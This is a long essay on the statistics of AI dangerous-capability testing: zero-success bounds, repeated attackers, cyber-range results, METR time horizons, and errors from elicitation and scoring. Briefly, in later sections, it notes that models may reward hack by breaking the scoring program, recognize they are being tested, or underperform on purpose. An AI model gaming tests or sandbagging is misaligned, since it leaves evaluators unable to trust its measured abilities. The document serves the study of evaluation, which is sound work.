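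A test that allows no successes can reject a safe model, just as the 59-run plan can reject a safe reactor. If the limit is 1 percent, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. If the tester instead planned 473 attempts and allowed one success, the same model would pass about 92 percent of the time.

In a reactor analysis, the choice between two such plans depends mainly on computing time. In an AI evaluation, a success also leaves a record of what the model did, and a misuser who found the same approach could repeat it. Before treating a success as the one permitted exception, a tester should rerun the model with hints from that record. If the model then succeeds often, the test has uncovered a dangerous method.

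### A user who keeps trying

A limit of 5 percent per attempt gives little protection against a user who keeps trying. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one success. With a 1 percent success rate, the chance is still 63 percent, and with 0.1 percent it is about 10 percent.

If a user makes 100 attempts, holding their overall chance of success to 5 percent requires a success rate per attempt of no more than about 1 in 1,950. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 5,840 attempts that all fail, which is 100 times the unrounded figure of 58.4 for a single attempt. The figure is 100 times larger because each block of 100 attempts represents one persistent user, and it takes about 58.4 blocks without a success to show that at most 5 percent of such users succeed.

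More users increase the required number of tests further. If 1,000 people could each make 100 attempts, and one success by anyone would be a disaster, the chance of any success across all 100,000 attempts has to stay within 5 percent. Showing this would take about 5.8 million tests without a success.

These figures assume that a user's attempts are independent. Someone who attacks a single network faces the same obstacles every time, so repetition may help less than the calculation implies, and not at all if the model always succeeds on some networks and never on the rest. But people also learn from failed attempts, and many can switch to an easier target, so repetition may also help more. Independence is a reasonable assumption for planning, though it is not the worst case.

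### The cost of the runs

The UK AI Security Institute published results in December 2026 that allow a rough estimate of what such tests cost. They come from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into). It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

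GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

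At $168 a run, the 59 failed runs needed for a 5 percent limit would cost about $10,000. The next table covers users who can make more than one attempt, with each user's overall chance of success still held at 5 percent.

| Independent attempts by one user | Highest success rate per attempt | Failures needed | Cost at $168 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 59 | About $10,000 |
| 10 | 0.51 percent | 585 | About $98,000 |
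| 100 | 0.051 percent | 5,841 | About $980,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051 percent | 58,404 | About $9.8 million |

A leading AI company could easily afford the first two rows, and could probably justify the third before a major release. A limit of one in a million would take 3 million runs and cost about $500 million. Fifty-nine runs of 15.4 hours would take 38 days one after another, but a tester can shorten this by running several copies of the network at once.

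The cost of ruling out a capability could be higher, because $168 is the median cost of a successful attempt. A model that cannot find a way in may keep working until it has used up its allowance of time or computing. A capable model is cheap to test, because a developer pays for the full series only if the model keeps failing. GPT-6.2 Astra would have ended a 59-run test on its first attempt.

#### What a dozen runs can show

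Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least 78 percent. The formula is symmetrical, so 12 failures in 12 runs would put an upper limit of 22 percent on a model's success rate. Sol's failures support this limit if it had the same number of attempts as the newer models.

A dozen runs each would therefore be enough to show that the newer model is better at this task, since one success rate would be at least 78 percent and the other at most 22. But they would be far too few to show that Sol cannot do it. A model with a 10 percent success rate would fail 12 times in a row about 28 percent of the time, yet a user making 20 independent attempts with it would have an 88 percent chance of getting in. Lowering the upper bound on Sol's success rate to 5 percent would have taken another 47 runs, all failures. Even then, the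 bound would apply only to the time, computing budget and prompts the institute used, and Thesis9 notes that the institute thought Sol might have done better with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts.

The institute used similar numbers of attempts in its evaluations before Zero Energy. These included The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, which involved an industrial control system. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No model had solved Cooling Tower before, but this was weak evidence that any particular earlier model couldn't solve it, because a model with a 20 percent success rate fails ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time.

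### An earlier calculation for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, used the same arithmetic to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans were then dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

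The 275 million miles come from the same rule of thumb as the 59 runs, roughly 3 divided by the permitted rate. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars, and that developers and regulators would need other kinds of evidence.

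An AI tester can collect attempts much faster than a car company could collect miles in 2016, because copies of a model can work in parallel and a failed attack on a simulated network hurts nobody. But the car company could test on the roads that passengers would later use, in ordinary traffic and weather, while no comparable stream of representative cyberattacks exists. In both cases, a substantial software change creates what is statistically a new product, so earlier miles or failed attempts may no longer count.

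### Repeated attempts at the same task

Testers often have only a few tasks and run the model on each one several times. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of six hacking tasks and fails all 60. These attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. The tenth failure at a task therefore adds much less information than the first, and the 60 failures don't justify the 4.9 percent upper limit on the average success rate that would apply if the attempts were independent draws from the whole population of tasks.

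Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-task correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if every attempt at a task has the same result. With N attempts in all and m at each task, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information, is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a model makes ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the assumed correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the 60 attempts are equivalent to 60 / 5.5, or about 11, independent ones. If all of them fail, the upper limit on the model's success rate is about 24 percent at 95 percent confidence, nearly five times the limit for 60 independent attempts.

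The next table shows how the limit changes if the tester spreads the same 60 attempts over more or fewer tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts at each task | Effective sample size | Rough upper limit after 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5 percent |
| 30 | 2 | 40 | 7 percent |
| 12 | 5 | 20 | 14 percent |
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 24 percent |
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 78 percent |

More attempts at the same six tasks would hardly help. With 100 attempts at each, the effective sample size would rise only from 10.9 to 11.9, and it could never exceed 12. With ten attempts per task, the tester would need 33 tasks to match 59 independent failures. The tester could instead use 59 tasks with one attempt at each, which takes far fewer runs but almost twice as many tasks.

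The limit of 24 percent is rough because the formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average and wasn't designed for samples with no successes. It is not unreasonably pessimistic, though. Suppose a model can solve 39 percent of the tasks in the population, with a success rate of 62 percent on each of those and zero on the others. Its average success rate is 24 percent and its within-task correlation is 0.5. The chance that it can't solve any of six randomly sampled tasks is 0.61 to the sixth power, or about 5 percent. If its success rates instead varied more smoothly from task to task, following a beta distribution, the same correlation would give a limit of about 16 percent.

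#### Why failures cannot reveal the correlation

The correlation of 0.5 in this example is an assumption that the 60 failures can't confirm. An analyst estimates the correlation by comparing how much results vary between tasks with how much they vary within a task, but when every attempt fails, results don't vary at all. The same 60 failures would give an upper limit of 9 percent if the correlation were 0.1 and 37 percent if it were 0.9.

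The tester has to estimate the correlation from an imperfect substitute, such as easier tasks that the model sometimes solves or a stronger model's results on the same tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, illustrates the problem with using easier tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that the company had grouped by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the "Elite" group. A correlation estimated from the challenges that the models sometimes solved could be much too low for the Elite ones, because those may all depend on a single skill that the easier ones do not require.

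Using a stronger model has a similar weakness. The Zero Energy results suggest that outcomes on one range can be close to all or nothing, because the two Astra models succeeded in all 23 of their combined completed runs and Sol always failed. This is a good reason to assume a high correlation, although we can't tell from a single range how much success would vary across other networks.

If the correlation were 1, any number of runs on one range would count as a single observation about networks in general. One failure gives an upper limit of 95 percent, which is practically no limit. The 22 percent computed above for 12 failures therefore applies to Zero Energy itself, and a claim about company networks in general would require testing on more networks.

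Building those networks would take much more effort than running the tests. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin. At that pace, one team would need about 25 years to produce 59 networks, even though running a model once on each might cost only $10,000. Models can probably speed up the construction, and simpler networks would take less time. But if a tester built all 59 from one template, the networks could share the same weaknesses, so the results would be correlated again.

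Shared mistakes have the same effect. On Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. If the error affected every run, repeating the test would not have averaged it out. According to Thesis9, the next version will have separate starting points outside and inside the network, which should show how much that initial access matters.

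### Current statistical practice

AI evaluators began to pay more attention to sampling error in the mid-2020s. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population and recommends reporting a standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to the next. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller calculates the error from the groups instead of treating each question as independent. On some popular benchmarks, this made the standard error more than three times as large.

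Error bars would help readers interpret the results on The Last Ones. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the previous version. If the two were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18 percent of the time by chance. The difference alone is therefore weak evidence of progress, though the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes real progress more likely.

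Miller's methods suit large benchmarks but can fail on small samples because they rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large sample approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show that error bars based on this theorem are often much too narrow when there are few results. They recommend Bayesian intervals or methods designed for small counts.

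The problem is most obvious when a model never succeeds. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, whether the model failed 3 times or 59. Clustering the standard errors doesn't help, because every result in every cluster is zero. With one success in 59 attempts, the normal approximation gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 4.5 percent, while the exact limit is 7.8 percent. A tester who used the approximation would wrongly conclude that the model's success rate was below 5 percent.

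*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a method developed by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, uses hierarchical Bayesian models to analyse small samples with several levels. In these models, each task has its own success rate, and the rates of related tasks come from a shared distribution. The analysis estimates the individual rates and the shared distribution together, so the estimate for a task with only a few attempts also draws on results from the other tasks and moves toward the group's average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are common when each result takes hours of an agent's work.

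This is probably the best available way to handle correlated tasks, because it estimates the variation between them instead of assuming it. But when the data are all zeros, as they are after 60 straight failures, that estimate depends mostly on the prior. An analyst who uses such a model to rule out a capability should therefore publish the prior and show how the bound changes under other priors.

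The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also taken up these methods. Its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, released in January 2026, recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty in their results. A second document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. This is the same distinction as the one between Zero Energy and company networks in general. Repeating the same questions reduces only the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark itself. NIST's statistical models also allow questions to differ in difficulty.

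These works mainly help evaluators estimate a model's ability or compare two models. Ruling out a capability requires an upper limit on the model's success rate, and the exact binomial limit is still the simplest choice when attempts are independent. When they are not, evaluators should either make one attempt at each of many tasks or state the correlation they assumed in calculating the limit.

### Forecasting successes too rare to observe

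Running three million tests is impractical for most tasks, so researchers have tried to predict rare behavior from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful response to each request in a sample, rather than only recording whether it does. These probabilities may be tiny, but they differ between requests, and the largest ones show how the highest probability is likely to grow as the number of requests increases.

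The researchers first estimate the probability for each request, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular response or by sampling many responses. They then take the requests with the highest probabilities and fit a curve to how quickly requests become rarer as the probability rises. Finally, they extend the curve to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

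Suppose a tester tries 1,000 requests. The tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-billion (10^−9) chance of producing the harmful response, and the most dangerous has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance. A tenfold step in rarity therefore shrank the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6, ignoring the minus sign. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues fit, each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by a third again, from 6 to 4, then 2.67, then 1.78. The most dangerous of a million requests would therefore produce the harmful response about 1.7 percent of the time. A test that asked each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have found no harmful responses.

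Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviors that included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They could predict risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used to make the forecast. Their forecasts of the risk from the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

That accuracy is useful to a developer judging whether a problem will appear after release, but it is not a 95 percent upper limit. About one forecast in seven was off by more than a factor of ten. The method also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the observed data and that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The first assumption held reasonably well in these experiments. The second is much harder to justify for deliberate misuse, because misusers would intentionally write requests unlike the tester's.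 The forecasts are therefore more convincing for accidental harm from ordinary use.

The method would also be hard to apply to a long hacking task. A tester can calculate a small probability for a short piece of text, but a successful attack may consist of thousands of actions that could take many different forms. When a model fails such a task, the tester usually learns only that it failed.

Testers can get more information by dividing the task into stages. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind start the model at each stage as though it had completed the earlier ones, measure its success rate there, and multiply the rates together. If a model completes each of four stages 20 percent of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 percent. A tester could measure the four rates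 fairly well with a few hundred short runs, whereas setting an upper limit of 0.16 percent by testing the whole task would require about 1,900 runs, all of them failures.

The estimate is accurate only if the chosen stages are the only route to the goal and a model's work at one stage does not affect its chances at the next. Real tasks often violate both conditions. A model may find a shortcut that skips a stage, or learn something at one stage that helps it later. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that the method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. An underestimate is the dangerous kind of error for a developer trying to show that a model is incapable. A high estimate is still a useful warning, but a low one can't replace complete runs of the task.

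## Uncertainties that more AI tests do not reduce

A developer could collect thousands of failed attempts and still be wrong about what a model can do. If the testers gave the model poor tools, or the scoring program fails to count some successes, repeating the test does not correct the error. Reactor analysts face the same problem with model discrepancy. They list the known sources of error, estimate the size of each and decide how to allow for it. An AI tester could draw up a similar list, called an uncertainty budget.

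The form of the allowance depends on the type of uncertainty. If the tester can sample an error, a probability distribution can describe it. If the tester knows the direction of an error but only its rough size, a fixed margin is more honest than a distribution. If an adversary controls the variable, the allowance should assume the worst case, as explained earlier. These choices are an inference from reactor practice. The table applies them to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

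| Source of error | Effect on the measured ability | Suggested allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Other people get more out of the model than the testers did | Too low | Worst case within a stated budget, plus a margin |
| More computing time or better tools after release | Too low | Fixed margin with an expiry date |
| Tasks that differ from real ones | Too high or too low | No credit for unrealistic difficulty or ease without field data |
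| Scoring errors | Too high or too low | Distribution, estimated by rereading a sample of runs |
| Unrepresentative human comparison group | Too high or too low | Distribution for individual variation, margin for a shared bias |
| Later changes to the model | Usually too low | A new test |

### How METR estimates task length

The best-known measurements with a published interval come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the measure described earlier, the task length in human working time at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls it the 50 percent time horizon. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure each task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times, it uses an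 estimate.

A model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) describes the curve it fits to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. From h and β, METR can calculate the task length for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

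For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. A developer trying to rule out an ability would care more about the task length at which the model almost always fails. On the same curve, the 5 percent horizon is roughly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. That figure is almost entirely extrapolated, because no task in the collection was longer than 30 hours.

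METR calculates the uncertainty interval with the bootstrap. It draws a new sample from its own data, first picking task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the estimates form the interval. Resampling whole families accounts for the similarity between related tasks, which an interval based only on the number of attempts would not.

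#### When a model outgrows the tasks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little less than half the central estimate, and the upper end is more than five times that estimate. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it cannot, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest available. In some resampled collections, the model therefore fails very few tasks, and the fitted curve reaches 50 percent at a task length far beyond that of the longest task.

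In the extreme case, if a model passed every attempt, the results would set no upper limit on its horizon, because a horizon of 100 hours would explain them as well as one of 10,000. They would still set a lower limit, which is useful for showing that a model is capable, but a safety claim needs the upper limit.

To keep the collection difficult enough for newer models, METR (2026) enlarged it in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

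The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can manage is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so METR extended its scale partly by accepting more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

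Other collections also cannot set an upper limit on a model's ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and gives only a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour because Astra solves nearly everything in the collection. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 percent on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench.

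#### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap covers the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It does not cover several other choices and errors. In its March analysis, METR estimated how each of these would change the 50 percent horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| A different but reasonable curve | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
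| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30 percent lower for leading models, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 60 |
| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | 10 to 15 percent lower for recent models |

If Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would have been strictly better. This is because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

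METR found that estimates from reasonable alternative analyses generally stayed inside the published interval, though sometimes only just. Leaving out the public tasks and correcting for errors in the human times lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the bottom of the interval. Most of the changes lowered the 50 percent horizon, so the published value was probably too high. Overestimating the horizon is safe for a developer who wants to show that a model is below a limit.

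The 5 percent horizon is much less stable than the 50 percent horizon. With all the tasks included, the correction for human times gives a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. Those two values imply a 5 percent horizon of about 350 hours, instead of 1,700. This one uncertain correction therefore changes the 50 percent horizon by about a third, but it changes the 5 percent horizon, which is the one that matters for ruling out an ability, by a factor of five. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates either, because measuring the 99 percent horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

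### Elicitation that falls short

METR's interval does not account for the testers' skill, which affects how well the model performs. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks and picks a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR's original study spent two to three engineer-weeks on this for two of its models and less on the others, and treated the resulting horizons as lower bounds. Someone with more time or a better idea could get a higher result from the same model.

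Two measurements suggest how large the shortfall can be. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* quotes 2025 figures in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark with low elicitation and 62.2 percent with high elicitation. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, recorded a score of 62.7 percent for the model with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider's own system. The model was already at its maximum reasoning effort when it got the lower score, so extra reasoning had not made up for the software.

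A tester might try to turn such gaps into a margin by comparing the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without better elicitation. Better elicitation multiplied the odds by about 3.3 on the coding benchmark and by about 600 on the puzzles. Suppose a model fails 59 hacking attempts in a row, which limits its success rate to 5 percent. The limit should rise to 15 percent if better elicitation would multiply the model's odds by 3.3, but to 97 percent, which is too high to be useful, if it would multiply them by 600.

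The comparison is crude because the standard puzzle software is meant to treat all models alike rather than get the most out of any one, and because an average over a benchmark may change differently from the success rate on a single dangerous task. Still, a tester has no obvious reason to expect the smaller factor.

A tester who knows the size of the shortfall can allow for it by running more attempts. If better elicitation would multiply the odds of success by 3.3, keeping a 5 percent limit requires a measured limit of about 1.6 percent, which takes 192 failures instead of 59. A factor of 600 would require about 34,000 failures. But the tester cannot learn from these failures which factor applies, and both figures assume that better elicitation has the same effect on every attempt.

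It therefore makes sense to treat elicitation as a worst case within a stated budget, like the list of methods limited by cost, and to claim nothing about an attacker who can spend far more. The added margin should be based on results from earlier models in the same field, such as the largest improvement outsiders achieved on hacking tasks after the developer finished its own tests.

A published study can measure its chosen model correctly and still give a poor idea of what attackers could already use, because more capable models may be available. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, in which the median paper tested a model 10.85 points behind the leading models on an index of AI capability at the time of the evaluation.

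#### More computing time and better tools

Every evaluation stops at some point. METR limits time and tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), then checks whether the model had enough. An attacker may spend more than the evaluation did, and the same money usually buys more later. On the Zero Energy cyber range, for example, GPT-6 Astra's successor found solutions at less than half the median cost.

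A tester can examine this error more easily than most by running the model at several budgets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts at $100, 4 percent at $200 and 8 percent at $400. The success rate shows no sign of levelling off at $400, and if the price of computing halves every year, in two years an attacker could buy for $400 what costs $1,600 today. If the success rate had stayed at 2 percent at all three budgets, a modest margin would be easier to defend, although that result would apply only to the tools used in the test.

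The tools used with a model can change as soon as it launches. OpenAI updated its Codex software alongside GPT-6 Astra to make computer use faster, and its announcement quotes another company that was putting the model into its own agent, Devin, on launch day. A test that ended before launch could not have covered every such combination of model and tools. Since the error grows with time, a fixed margin should have an expiry date.

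### Tasks that differ from real ones

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Most work is messier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. METR also found that models perform substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

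The November update added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, so these results are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

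Records of real work show a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff gave to AI agents. The horizons at an 80 percent success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam compared real work with horizons estimated from the models' scores on a general capability index, not with horizons METR measured. Employees also choose which tasks to delegate, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. However, these factors are unlikely to explain all of a more than thirtyfold difference, and METR's own results on messy tasks show a gap in the same direction.

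Dividing a model's measured ability by 30 and declaring the model safe would be a mistake, because the discount varies too much between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. Someone misusing a model can choose the kind of work that suits it. Many attacks on computers are also easy to check (an attacker knows at once whether a password works), so they may resemble METR's tidy tasks more than an office worker's assignments.

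A developer should therefore take no credit for a test seeming easier than the real task unless it has field data on that kind of task. With such data, it can treat the difference between test and real performance as a distribution, using records of many real tasks in the way a reactor engineer uses the ratios from the Marviken flow tests. For weapons and serious cyberattacks, there are fortunately few real cases, so a cautious tester has to assume that a model that succeeds in the test would also succeed outside it.

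### Scoring errors

Scoring errors can raise or lower a result. A broken task or an overly strict scoring program can turn a success into a recorded failure. A model may also find a way to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for reward hacking with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before it corrects any scores.

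If a scoring program misses one success in five, the upper limit on the model's success rate after 59 recorded failures rises from 5 percent to about 6.2 percent. If the program wrongly records a success in 1 percent of runs, a test that allows no successes in 59 attempts would have a 45 percent chance of rejecting a completely incapable model.

Grading error is the easiest of these uncertainties to measure, because the evidence is already on file. Reviewers can read every run in a 59-run test. If there are thousands of runs, they can reread a random sample, but the sample must be large to support a limit on very rare successes. If reviewers reread 59 recorded failures and find no mistake, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of the failures were really successes. That limit is too weak to support a claim that the model succeeds in less than 1 percent of attempts.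 Such a claim would take at least 299 rereadings, and even then there would be no allowance for other errors.

Reviewers also have to decide what a success means for the claim. If a model passes a hacking test by breaking into the scoring program, it has failed the assigned task, but the run still shows that the model can hack.

Mistakes can also enter the analysis after scoring. Until March 2026, METR's curve fit included a term that made every curve a little too flat. Removing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. More runs would not have corrected this error, and METR's interval could not have reflected it, because every resampled fit contained the same term.

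### Unrepresentative human comparison groups

A test needs a human comparison only if its limit refers to people, as many limits do. For example, METR's unit is human working time, and OpenAI's biological threshold refers to a novice with the tools of 2021. The choice of people can therefore change the result even when the model's performance stays the same.

METR's participants have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended leading universities. But they know less about each task than someone who works on the same project every day, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. They probably take longer than someone who knows the project well, which makes the model's time horizon look longer too.

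Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If only the fastest or most skilled people finish a task, their average time makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This error is dangerous for a developer trying to stay below a limit, because a model could exceed the limit while its measured horizon remains under it.

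METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of its estimates within a factor of four. Many of these errors cancel out across tasks, so including them widened the intervals by only 14 percent in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But if all the participants were unusually slow or fast, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the errors would not cancel out, and the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

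The analyst can draw individual errors from a distribution and include them in the interval, but a shared error needs a separate margin, because the analyst cannot tell from a sample of people recruited in one way how another group would have performed.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A safety margin of "ten times longer" could provide far less protection in some parts of the scale than in others.

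In trials of how much a model helps people with weapons, volunteers who attempt a harmless substitute task may give up sooner than someone with a serious grievance and several months to spare, so the trial can underestimate how much the model would help. A developer can recruit more persistent participants or give them more time, but adding more volunteers of the same kind would only make the estimate for that group more precise.

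A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, or it may underperform on purpose. Its test results then do not represent its behavior in use.

### Later changes and how long a result lasts

Of these uncertainties, a change to the model needs the least statistics to address. Extra training, a new version under the same name, or the removal of safeguards can give users a model that nobody tested. A margin is a poor remedy because the size of the change depends on decisions not yet made. The developer should test again after its own changes. If outsiders can retrain the model, as they can when a company publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the original test has to include the retraining that a misuser could afford, because the developer cannot withdraw the model later.

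A test result can stay valid longer for an unchanged model than for a company's latest product, because METR's trend describes successive models. If a developer finds that its current model is a factor of four below some limit on task length, and task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a new model will reach the limit in a little over seven months. The old model will not improve at that rate, though new tools may still raise its results.

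The average pace of growth in the measured horizon can be misleading. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to Cotra, and the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. A rule that required a new test every six months would have missed that increase, so a change of model should trigger a new test regardless of the date.

The pace may also be increasing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion, after studying Anthropic's internal work in October, that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A margin that would have lasted six months at the earlier pace would then last about three, with a range of two to four and a half.

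### What could serve as validation

Reactor analysts test their codes against experiments they did not use to set the codes' constants. The closest equivalent for AI would be a prediction made before release that could later be compared with what happened. For example, a developer might publish an upper limit on a model's success rate at a particular task, assuming a stated budget. Other teams could then try to exceed the limit with that budget.

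Such a program could eventually measure the reliability of the whole method. If a developer had published 59 limits and independent efforts had exceeded none, it could say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of its limits hold, provided the limits were statistically independent. Limits for the same model would not be independent, because one badly chosen scaffold could make them all too low. A developer that sets 20 limits for each of three models would have 60 limits, but the effective number might be closer to three.

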